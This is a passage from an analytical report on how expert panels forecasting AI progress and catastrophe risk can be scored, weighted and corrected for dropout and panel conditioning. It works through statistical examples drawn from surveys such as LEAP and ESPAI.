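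Members' written reasons suggest that they may react differently to the same bad news. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. But some thought that smaller disasters would act as warnings and lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. After a serious accident followed by strict new rules, these members might lower their estimates while others raised theirs. The median could then stay at 5% even if nearly everyone's estimate had changed.

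Members do expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035. Multiplying the experts' median of 62% by that even chance gives a rough 31% chance of such an event within about nine years. Researchers may therefore be able to use the panel to study how members respond to one, if the institute keeps it going well beyond the planned minimum of three years.

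### Waiting for a second answer

In September 2026 the institute launched a separate, much faster-moving series on catastrophe, a dashboard on which four leading AI models forecast many of the same risks. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts. On 10 September the median was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, both more than twice the experts' figures from Wave 9.

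The dashboard is easy to update but has the same weakness as a repeated cross-section. It uses the highest-scoring models on an index of AI capabilities, so new models will replace old ones. At launch, the forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, to 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If a new model with a forecast of 8% replaced Opus 5, the median would rise from 6% to somewhere between 6.75% and 7.5%, even though no model had changed its forecast.

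The human experts' answers to the catastrophe question are still available from only one wave. The newest wave with published results appears to be Wave 10, from June and July 2026, on the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow. The median expert saw a 10% chance of a catastrophe in the same rapid scenario. Wave 10's published results do not include the catastrophe question, and in September the institute was still using the Wave 9 figures as its experts' view.

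No published LEAP result therefore shows whether any individual's estimate of catastrophe has gone up or down. The panelists also gave those answers before the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, two days after Wave 9 closed, and before an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark in July.

Repeating the question would reliably detect only a fairly large shift in the average answer. If 264 people answered both times, their answers varied as much as ESPAI's did (a standard deviation of 23 points), and the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the average change would be about 0.9 points. The average would have to move by about 2.5 points for the panel to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

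## Can a panel show whose changing beliefs deserve more weight?

When the Forecasting Research Institute repeats LEAP's questions on catastrophe, some members will probably have become more worried and others less, and it isn't practical to wait until 2100 to find out who was right. But members have also forecast events only a year or two away. The institute can score those forecasts and check whether the members who later raised their estimates of catastrophe had forecast more accurately than those who lowered theirs. A survey of new samples can compare accuracy with risk estimates within one wave, if the organisers keep each person's answers together until the forecasts can be scored, but it can't connect either measure to what the same person believes later.

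### How to score a probability

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For a yes-or-no question, the most common is the Brier score,

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In the 2022 Persuasion Tournament, for example, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by July 2025. Experts gave an 8.6% chance. AI systems reached that level that month, so the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95 and the experts' is about 0.84. If they had not, both scores would have been below 0.01.

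The Brier score is proper, like the rules LEAP uses, because honest answers do best on average. Someone who believes the probability is q and reports p expects a Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Scoring people on the plain distance between p and o would not be proper. Anyone who believed an event had a 30% chance would then expect the best score from reporting 0%.

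### The Persuasion Tournament three years on

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. That September, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results on three language model tests (competition mathematics, exam questions and questions about long texts) and at the Olympiad.

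| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and this expectation made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 from superforecasters. The actual cost was $7.50. If a score is based only on AI questions, a general habit of expecting fast change can therefore look like skill when change is fast.

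The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant, while a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend.

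The Forecasting Research Institute then compared each participant's accuracy on short-term forecasts with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the results gave no reason to side with the optimists or the pessimists.

They don't rule out a modest relationship, though. Even with answers from all 169 participants, a correlation would need to be about 0.15 to count as significant. Luck in the accuracy scores also weakens any correlation with them. If r is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting skill, the correlation to expect is

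true correlation × √r

If the true correlation is 0.3 and the reliability r is 0.25, the expected observed correlation is 0.15, so a study of this size would miss the relationship about half the time.

### A prize problem solved early

LEAP's forecasts are newer, but events have already made two of them out of date. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), which ran from 18 August to 15 September 2025, asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. The experts disagreed widely, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives 81% for the top quarter and 30% for the bottom quarter.

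On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, with a computer-checked proof. Live Science covered it that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". On the 2040 question, an expert who had said 81% now has a Brier score of 0.04, where lower is better, compared with 0.16 for one who had said 60% and 0.49 for one who had said 30%.

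How surprised the panel should be depends on the deadline. According to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*, the median expert had given only a 20% chance for 2030, a forecast that scores 0.64. A single event can therefore make the same person look fairly good on one deadline and poor on another.

Ranking members on these scores now would be unfair. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve "yes" at any time but can't resolve "no" until 2040, so early scoring favours people who give high probabilities to everything. Suppose ten events each have a 20% chance of happening by 2040, and two happen in the first year. On those two, a member who said 90% for all ten scores 0.01 (lower is better), while a member who correctly said 20% scores 0.64. If the other eight never happen, the final averages are 0.65 for the first member and 0.16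 for the second. Ranking members fairly requires waiting until the deadline or using questions with close deadlines.

Whether a forecast is right also depends on how the question is worded. A stricter question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. Someone could have been right to expect both an AI-assisted solution in 2026 and a long wait for one that meets these rules.

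### A year's progress in eighteen days

While LEAP's Wave 8 was open, METR published an 80% time horizon for the Mythos preview. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI system should succeed 80% of the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

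The same wave asked members to forecast the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. Within 18 days of the survey's opening, Mythos raised the longest horizon from 1.5 hours to 3.1 hours. That was over four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected in more than eight months.

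The median expert's forecast implied that the 80% horizon would double about every seven months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is from 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the May figure would grow to about 11 hours by late November. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites an estimate of 26.7 hours for 1 September, extrapolated from a different index of AI capabilities. Neither number is a METR measurement of the 80% horizon, but the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours was almost certainly too low.

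Scoring individuals on this question is hard because the outcome is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time hardly changed. The May figure could therefore represent a horizon anywhere from 1.3 to 7 hours. A fair score must also account for whether each person answered before or after METR published that figure.

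The institute does not appear to have published any wider scoring of LEAP's forecasts. It could begin, since it can link each member's answers on many short-term questions to the estimates of catastrophe they gave in Wave 9.

### Skill or luck

A better forecaster often scores worse than a weaker one over a small number of questions. Suppose each event in a set has a 30% chance, and one forecaster always says 30% while another always says 40%. The forecaster who says 40% gets the better Brier score more than 20% of the time over 38 independent questions, and 45% of the time over eight.

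Real questions are not independent, because one breakthrough can settle several of them at once. If every pair of n questions has a correlation of c, together they are worth about

n/(1 + (n − 1)c)

independent questions. With a correlation of only 0.1, the tournament's 38 questions would be worth about eight. The four AI outcomes in the table are presumably much more closely related, and with a correlation of 0.5 they would be worth 1.6. LEAP's two overtaken forecasts largely measure the same thing as well, namely whether a member expected AI to improve very quickly in 2026.

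Even well-organised contests can have trouble showing whose forecasts deserve more weight. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems by 0.26 points per question, but this lead was so small relative to the variation between questions that the p-value was 0.935.

Regression to the mean affects rankings too, so people at the top tend to do less well the next time. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, came third of 421 people in a survey that asked for forecasts about AI in 2025. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at around 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. One miss doesn't make her a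 poor forecaster, but she made it despite her high ranking the year before.

### From benchmarks to catastrophe

The survey in which Cotra did so well also shows that accuracy may not carry over from one kind of question to another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the survey's median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five tests of AI ability, one made up of open-ended machine learning problems and the other of very hard mathematics problems. But the same forecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of three AI companies to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, which it did.

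Respondents who expected machines to outperform humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Three-quarters of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, so the survey provides little evidence on whether less worried people forecast better.

People's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe depend on how fast they expect AI to advance and what they expect to happen if it does. Benchmark questions test only the first expectation. The two sides in the 2023 adversarial collaboration nearly agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2100, so they would have scored about the same on those forecasts. However, they disagreed about when humans would lose control, and that disagreement might have shown up in forecasts about the 2030s and 2040s.

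No one can score the catastrophe estimates directly either. If one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% in every five-year period and another puts it at 1%, each period without a catastrophe favours the lower estimate by a factor of 0.997/0.99, or about 1.007. It would take about 425 such periods, more than 2,000 years, for the evidence to favour the lower estimate by twenty to one.

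Large studies of forecasting don't fill this gap. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions, with deadlines from hours to years away. Events generally happened about as often as the collective forecasts implied, but forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, raises the same problem for AI forecasting systems, which now match or beat top humans on ordinary questions. Researchers don't yet know how much worse these systems do on less ordinary questions, such as what would follow if another event happened.

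LEAP's members have also forecast smaller disasters. Forecasts of such events, and of how governments respond to them, are a better test because they depend on beliefs about harm as well as technical progress. A forecast of one event would be very little evidence of a member's judgement of danger, but accuracy on a few dozen varied questions of this kind would be better evidence than accuracy on any number of questions about mathematics benchmarks.

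### Should accurate members count for more?

One reason to weight forecasters by accuracy is that the alternatives are weak. An equal-weighted average gives careful and careless forecasters the same weight, and weighting by seniority or fame assumes that senior or famous people have good judgement. Accuracy scores at least show that someone has been right about something. The large gap between the tournament's participants and the public suggests that these scores can identify people who are poor at forecasting or put little effort into it.

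The case for giving some people more weight is much weaker among those who are already well informed. The differences between the tournament's groups could be due to chance, so weights based on them would mostly reflect luck. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants, and giving most of the weight to a few top scorers would lose some of that benefit. If only a quarter of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, someone who scores one standard deviation above average should be treated as only a quarter of a standard deviation better than average, so the weights should be nearly equal.

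Changing the weights between waves can also create a false trend. The tournament's median forecasts for extinction from AI were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, which average 1.7% with equal weights. If the organisers then gave the experts 80% of the weight because they had underestimated AI progress by less, the average would rise to 2.5% without anyone changing their mind. This has the same effect as a change in the panel's composition. The remedy is to apply one set of weights to every wave and publish the unweighted series next to the weighted one.

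Comparing members' accuracy with their later revisions can also mislead. People who underestimated AI's progress have the most to learn from it, so they should revise their estimates the most. Those who expected it may barely change theirs, because they had already allowed for it. If LEAP's best forecasters don't change their estimates of catastrophe after 2026, that won't show that the year's events were unimportant. The less accurate members may be catching up with them, in which case the two groups' estimates should move closer together.

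LEAP would also have difficulty detecting whether more accurate members revise their estimates differently from less accurate ones. If the institute split 264 returning members into halves by accuracy, the difference between the halves' average revisions would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, twice that of the whole panel's average change. The true difference would have to be about five points, as large as the experts' median estimate for 2100, for the panel to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

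For now, accuracy scores are better used to weight only the part of the forecast they test. In LEAP's Wave 9, the expert medians for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Suppose these were the only two scenarios, and the panel as a whole gave rapid progress a 20% chance while the members with the best record on AI's abilities gave it 40%. Using the 40% figure would raise the combined estimate of catastrophe from 3.6% to 5.2%. For the 2% and 10% figures, all members' answers should count equally until members have a record of forecasting harm.

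## Who drops out, and how far can that distort the result?

Every trend from LEAP depends on the members who were still answering at the later date. If the people who left had much the same views as those who stayed, and their views changed in the same way, losing them only makes the results less precise. But if they left because of what they had come to believe about AI, the panel could show a trend that never happened or miss a real one.

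### When a missing answer does harm

Suppose 100 experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, and 75 of them answer again a year later. Statisticians have names for three reasons why the other 25 answers might be missing.

Answers are "missing completely at random" if dropping out is unrelated to people's views or characteristics, which is nearly true when a spam filter catches an invitation. The remaining 75 are then a random sample of the original 100, and the only effect is that the standard error is about 15% larger (√(100/75) ≈ 1.15).

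"Missing at random" confusingly means that the chance of leaving depends only on facts the organisers have on record, such as a member's job or first answer. For example, policy staff might leave more often than economists, but the policy staff who leave think the same as those with similar records who stay. The raw average would then be wrong, but the organisers could correct it.

Answers are "missing not at random" if people leave because of the belief being surveyed, in a way that the records don't capture. Researchers can't tell how large the resulting bias is from the answers of those who stayed, because they would also need the missing answers.

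Members of an AI panel could plausibly drop out because of their beliefs about AI. A researcher who comes to expect very rapid AI progress might join a leading laboratory and stop answering surveys because her employer restricts outside statements. Someone who decides that the risk is overblown may lose interest in a monthly questionnaire, and someone who becomes very alarmed may give up forecasting to campaign. Losing alarmed members makes the panel look less worried than its original membership, while losing sceptics makes it look more worried, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

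Better records can make some of these cases correctable. If the organisers know who moved to a laboratory, they can give extra weight to the laboratory staff who still answer. That works only if those staff have similar views to the ones who stopped answering.

### How many people has LEAP lost?

Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between Waves 1 and 2, and by 4% between Waves 2 and 3. The second fall ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy staff. The large early loss is consistent with some people trying the survey once and deciding it was too much work.

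The 23% fall is hard to reconcile with LEAP's Wave 2 report, which counts 277 experts. A 23% fall to 277 would require about 360 experts in Wave 1, but only 339 completed any of the first three waves. If all 277 completed Wave 2, the fall was at most 18%. Some of them may have answered only part of the survey, or the 23% may describe the whole panel, including the public group, which could have shrunk by as much as 27%.

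The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both Wave 1 and Wave 8, which ran in the spring of 2026. At most 399 people from those groups (339 experts and 60 superforecasters) could have answered Wave 1, so at least 66% of those who did also answered Wave 8. Wave 2 had 335 respondents from the two groups. If Wave 1 had at least as many, the share was no higher than 79%.

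That is a respectable result for such a demanding monthly survey. If the panel had lost 23% of its members at first and then 4% at every wave, about 60% would have been left by Wave 8 (0.77 × 0.96⁶), rather than 66%. Either the losses slowed or some people came back. Wagner, Leissou and colleagues point out in *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging* that attrition can be temporary and that organisers often can't tell at the time whether someone has left for good. A LEAP member who was on holiday during Wave 8 counts as lost in the 66% figure, even if she answered Wave 9.

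The institute's summaries of Waves 9 and 10 do not give the number of respondents. People who left before Wave 9 never answered LEAP's questions about catastrophe. If sceptics were more likely to leave during the first year, the median of 5% for 2100 was already too high as a measure of the original members' views, and asking the same people again would not reveal the problem. The institute could look for signs of this bias by comparing the Wave 1 answers of members who had left by Wave 9 with the answers of those who remained.

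### Economists have had this problem for decades

The US Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked economists for quarterly forecasts since 1968, and its membership has changed continually. Analysts traditionally average each quarter's forecasts and study how the average moves. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2011) warn in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts* that this mixes changes in what individual forecasters expect with changes in who answered.

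The resulting trend can even go in the wrong direction. For example, a panel's average level of worry can rise because its least worried members have left, even though those who stayed have become less worried. Engelberg and colleagues recommend following each forecaster's predictions over time. This still leaves gaps where someone didn't reply, but it makes them visible.

The problem persists in the European Central Bank's equivalent survey, in which forecasters skip rounds and reappear after long gaps. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026) found that standard ways of combining its forecasts can produce artificial jumps. One of these is averaging whoever replied, which seems neutral but amounts to assuming that the absent forecasters would have given the same average answer as those who were present.

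Whether people who leave differ from those who stay seems to depend on what is measured. *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?* (Clements, 2021) compared forecasts in the US survey. When forecasters assigned probabilities to ranges of inflation, recent joiners and people about to leave were less accurate than regular participants. The same kind of forecast for economic growth showed no difference between the groups, although leavers' single-number growth forecasts were less accurate. Once Clements allowed for lasting differences between individuals, fewer gaps remained, and leavers' inflation forecasts were no longer less accurate.

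These are differences in accuracy, but researchers tracking beliefs about AI risk need to know about differences in belief. Accuracy still matters for LEAP, because it also plans to score its members. If its weaker forecasters are more likely to leave, the panel's average accuracy will improve over time without anyone becoming a better forecaster.

### The people who never joined

LEAP lost far more people at the invitation stage than it has since. Murphy and colleagues compared the people who answered Wave 1 with the lists they had recruited from. The two groups had similar levels of experience, and 50% of respondents and 56% of those invited had spent more than ten years in the field. The highly cited computer scientists who took part averaged slightly fewer citations than those on the list (120,000 against 148,000).

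Two differences were much larger. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. Staff at top AI laboratories made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. Their employers may have discouraged them from taking part, but they might also have declined because they were busy and well paid.

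The definition of effective altruism ties is broad and includes people whose employer has received funding from the movement and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or catastrophic risk. Having such ties is therefore a rough sign of concern about AI, and people with them were twice as common among the respondents as on the list.

Murphy and colleagues corrected for such differences by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. Raking gives each respondent a weight and adjusts the weights for one characteristic at a time until the weighted sample resembles the list on all of them. The table shows a simplified version with 100 respondents and the two characteristics above. The percentages are LEAP's, but the overlap of four people is invented.

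| | Respondents | After matching effective altruism ties | After matching laboratory staff | After further rounds | Final weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Effective altruism ties only | 24 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| Top laboratory only | 4 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 13.2 | 3.3 |
| Neither | 68 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 1.1 |
| **Share with effective altruism ties** | **28%** | **14%** | **15.9%** | **14%** | |
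| **Share at top laboratories** | **8%** | **6.8%** | **18%** | **18%** | |

The analyst first halves the weight of everyone with effective altruism ties (14/28) and multiplies everyone else's by 86/72. This brings the effective altruism share to 14% but leaves laboratory staff at 6.8%. The analyst then multiplies the laboratory staff's weights by 18/6.8 and reduces everyone else's to keep the total constant. Laboratory staff are now at 18%, but the effective altruism share has risen to 15.9%. The analyst repeats both steps, and the corrections get smaller each round.

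The correction makes the estimate less precise. Four laboratory staff without effective altruism ties now represent more than 13 people, so one odd answer among them has over three times the influence it would have without weighting. The usual formula for the effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), gives about 76, which means the 100 weighted answers are about as precise as 76 unweighted ones.

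LEAP's actual weights also account for age, experience, gender, continent and education, and they give the four fields equal weight. In Wave 1, they lowered the effective altruism share to 12% and raised the laboratory share to 16%, both close to their targets.

The weights hardly changed LEAP's results. Murphy and colleagues measured the gap between the weighted and unweighted medians for every forecast in the first three waves, in standard deviations of the answers. Among experts, the typical gap was zero in all three waves. The largest was 0.38 standard deviations, or nearly eight points on a question whose answers have a standard deviation of 20 points.

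This is reassuring about the forecasts it covers, on subjects such as electricity use, drug discovery and AI companions. It is less reassuring about forecasts of catastrophe, where effective altruism ties should matter more. If people with those ties put the risk at 20% on average and everyone else put it at 5%, the unweighted average would be 9.2%, compared with 7.1% for a sample that matched the list.

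Raking also can't correct for beliefs that the records leave out. Suppose that half of the invited experts with no effective altruism ties put the risk at 2% and the other half at 10%, for a true average of 6%. If the more worried half are twice as likely to respond, the respondents will average 7.3%. They all have the same recorded characteristics, so raking weights them equally and the average stays at 7.3%. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting variables may not capture all the variation in opinion.

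### Weighting by the chance of staying

Organisers have a much better record of people who leave after answering at least once than of people who never answer, because it includes their earlier forecasts. They can use this record to estimate each member's chance of staying, then weight each person who stays by one divided by that chance. Someone who stays after having a 50% chance of doing so counts twice, once for herself and once for a similar person who left.

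In this example, 100 people start with an average estimate of 11%. Half have estimates averaging 2%, and the other half have estimates averaging 20%. The low group is more likely to leave.

| First estimate | People | Stayed | Chance of staying | Weight | Stayers' second average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 30 | 60% | 1.67 | 3% |
| High | 50 | 45 | 90% | 1.11 | 20% |

Without weights, the 75 people who stayed average 13.2% the second time, which looks like a rise of 2.2 points. With the weights, each group counts as 50 people again and the average is 11.5%. Most of the apparent rise came from people with low estimates leaving.

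The weighted figure is right only if the leavers changed their minds in the same way as the stayers who started in the same group. Suppose instead that the 20 people who left the low group did so because they had come to think the risk was negligible, and would now say 0.5%. The low group's true average would still be 2%. If the high group's leavers hadn't changed their minds, the overall average would still be 11%, and the weighted result would show a half-point rise that hadn't happened.

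Organisers have to estimate each member's chance of staying in the panel, usually with a regression on members' characteristics, earlier answers and record of missed surveys. If only one in twenty members of a group stays, each remaining member gets a weight of 20. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which adds a little bias but makes the results less variable.

### Assuming the worst

A more cautious approach makes no assumption about the leavers at all. If 75 of 100 members stay and 30% of those raised their estimates, the stayers who moved up make up 22.5% of the original group. If none of the 25 leavers raised their estimates, the true share is 22.5%. If all of them did, it is 47.5%. With r for the share who stayed and s for the share of stayers who raised their estimates, the limits are

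lowest: r × s

highest: r × s + (1 − r)

The gap between the limits equals the share who left, so unlike a standard error, it doesn't shrink as the panel grows. A panel of 10,000 that loses a quarter of its members still has a 25-point gap.

On LEAP's first repeated question, about 40 of the 264 matched experts and superforecasters raised their rating of AI's impact by more than one level, and about 29 lowered theirs by more than one. If 135 others answered Wave 1 and then left, the share of the original group whose rating rose this much could be from 10% to 44%, and the share whose rating fell this much could be from 7% to 41%. Without assumptions about how those who left would have answered, we can't tell which share was larger.

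Dropout can also distort medians. If 34% of the original members are missing, the full panel's median could lie anywhere between roughly the 24th and 76th percentiles of the answers of those who remain. On LEAP's question about AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, the middle half of experts' answers ran from 30% to 81%, so a loss of that size would leave the median very uncertain.

These limits are wide because they allow for absurd possibilities, such as every leaver having become a convert. Asking how different the leavers would have to be to overturn a result is often more useful. The average rating of AI's impact among the 264 matched members rose by about 0.24 levels. To cancel that rise across the original group, the 135 leavers would have to have lowered their ratings by an average of 0.47 levels (0.24 × 264/135). They lived through the same nine months of AI news, so a fall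 that large seems unlikely, and the rise probably holds for the original group.

Organisers can also narrow the limits by getting answers from some of the people who left. In the first example, suppose 15 of the 25 answer a single question, and three say they have raised their estimates. The true share is then between 25.5% and 35.5%. A one-minute survey of people who have dropped out could therefore be more useful than a long survey of the remaining members.

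### What keeps people answering

Wagner and colleagues divide attrition into failures to find people, to get a response from them, and to persuade them to take part. Their review covers studies of older people, so its findings on frailty and care homes have little bearing on AI researchers, but its advice on finding people applies more widely.

Many of those studies ask members to name a relative or friend who will know where they are. In the US Health and Retirement Study, members who had named someone after their 2016 interview had a response rate 18.5 percentage points higher in 2018 than those who had not, and the gap was 28.1 points by 2022. Wagner and colleagues caution that nobody knows how much of this is due to using the contacts, because people willing to name someone may be more committed to the study.

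Wagner and colleagues cite research showing that people who said they planned to move house were much more likely to be hard to find later. For AI researchers, the equivalent is changing employer, which often means losing an e-mail address. A panel of AI experts could ask members whether they expect to change jobs and request a personal address from those who do. The answers would also give the organisers a record of moves to laboratories, which they need for weighting.

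Frequent surveys and heavy demands on members' time are also associated with attrition. LEAP's monthly surveys take the median expert nearly nine hours a year (12 × 44 minutes). But LEAP pays for each completed survey separately, so someone who misses a month loses only that month's payment and still has a reason to return. Past participation is one of the best predictors of future participation, so members who have just missed a survey are the obvious people to follow up with.

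### A fair comparison with the 85%

LEAP's loss of between a fifth and a third of its panel comes on top of a lower initial response rate than ESPAI's, which makes it harder to infer from the panel what the whole field thinks. In ESPAI's 2023 wave, 15% of the researchers contacted responded, whereas 7% of the people on LEAP's expert lists took part. If two-thirds of that 7% were still answering at Wave 8, they made up less than 5% of the lists.

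Worst-case limits don't help with either survey, because more than half of the answers are missing and the true median could be any value. Both surveys have to rely on indirect evidence that refusers are not very different from respondents, such as comparisons of the two groups' jobs and citations.

The panel is better at showing whether its own members have changed their views. Suppose 40 of 100 members put the risk at 10% or more in the first wave, and 33 of the 75 who stay do so in the second. Depending on the views of the 25 who left, between 33 and 58 of the original 100 now put the risk that high, so the change is between a fall of 7 percentage points and a rise of 18. If two surveys of new samples found the same percentages (40% and 44%) with a 15% response rate, the share among everyone invited could have risen or fallen by up to about 85 points. Part of the panel's advantage is that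 its range covers only the people who agreed to join, rather than everyone invited.

A panel's losses, however, accumulate over time, while a steady bias in new samples largely cancels out when surveys are compared. If LEAP lost just 4% of its members at each wave and the institute recruited no new ones, half would be gone after 17 waves, well before LEAP's planned three years were up.

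## Does being asked again change what people believe?

Even if no members leave, a panel could become less representative of its field because its members have spent months answering questions about AI and other experts have not. This effect, called panel conditioning, can change what people believe or only how they report it, so the published figure can change even without any news about AI.

### How a questionnaire could move the answers

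The most obvious way a survey can change beliefs is by making people curious about the question. A panel member who has to give a probability of catastrophe in June may spend part of July reading about it. Her estimate will probably fall if she comes across the superforecasters' 0.38%, and rise if she comes across a public warning signed by AI researchers. The spread of estimates narrows if everyone reads the same few sources, and widens if people look for support for what they already think.

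People can change their estimates by thinking harder about the question, even if they look nothing up. Someone who says 10% offhand may later decide that a catastrophe needs three things to happen, with chances of 50%, 40% and 20%, and arrive at 4%. Another person who also said 10% may list four independent ways AI could cause a catastrophe, give each a 4% chance, and arrive at about 15%. Thinking more could therefore move estimates in either direction, and it would widen the spread if people approach the question differently.

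Practice with probabilities is more likely to push the average down. Some people answering such a question for the first time write 50% to mean they have no idea. Suppose 100 people all think the risk is around 2%, but ten of them write 50% for this reason. The mean is 6.8% and the median is 2%. Once those ten learn to express what they think, the mean falls to 2%, the median stays the same, and the spread disappears, although nobody has become less worried.

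Panel members who remember their last answer, or who wrote a paragraph defending it, may repeat it to seem consistent even if their belief has changed. If everyone's belief rises by four points but half the members repeat their old figure, the average answer rises by only two. The repeated answers also raise the correlation between waves, which makes the panel look more precise than it is.

Seeing published results may move panel members' answers towards the middle of the group, as the histograms in a Delphi study can. On ESPAI's question about extinction within 100 years, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. If every respondent moved a fifth of the way towards the median, the mean would fall to 12.5% and the gaps between answers would shrink by a fifth, but the median would not change.

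Panel members also get bored, and then give whatever answer is quickest, such as zero, 50% or the round number they gave last time. The answers bunch together on a few values, with zeros lowering the average and fifties raising it.

Several of these effects would lower a panel's mean without changing its median, but that pattern does not prove conditioning. Between 2022 and 2023, ESPAI's mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell while the median stayed the same, even though most of the 2023 respondents were new to the survey.

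### Separating conditioning from news

If a member's answers change over a year, the cause could be conditioning or the news. To separate the two, researchers usually ask new and experienced members the same question on the same date. Both groups have lived through the same events, so any gap between their answers comes from the earlier surveys, from differences between the people, or from chance. Ideally the organisers decide at random who starts when, so that attrition is the main remaining source of systematic differences between the groups.

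Suppose an institute recruits 400 experts at the same time. A random half start taking surveys in January, and the other half take their first survey in December. By then, 50 of the early starters have left. The figures below, which are invented, are the experts' average estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

| Group | People | January | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early starters who stayed | 150 | 9% | 9% |
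| Early starters who left | 50 | 13% | no answer |
| All early starters | 200 | 10% | |
| Late starters | 200 | not asked | 12% |

Because start dates were assigned at random, the late starters would also have averaged about 10% in January. They averaged 12% in December, which suggests that opinion rose by two points over the year. The panel's published average fell from 10% to 9%, so anyone relying on it alone would have wrongly concluded that opinion had fallen.

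In December the experienced members are three points below the newcomers. Attrition explains one of those points, since the people who stayed were already a point below the full group in January. If they had reacted to the year's news as the newcomers did, they would have reached 11%, but they are still at 9%, so conditioning accounts for the other two points. This calculation assumes that the news affected the kind of people who stay as much as the kind who leave.

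Experts disagree so much about catastrophe that a test of this size would be weak. If answers have a standard deviation of 23 points, as on ESPAI's general extinction question in 2023, the standard error of the three-point gap is

23 × √(1/150 + 1/200) ≈ 2.5 points

An institute would need about 920 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap, but LEAP has 339 experts in all. Combining many questions or many entry dates would help, and economists have measured conditioning in inflation surveys this way.

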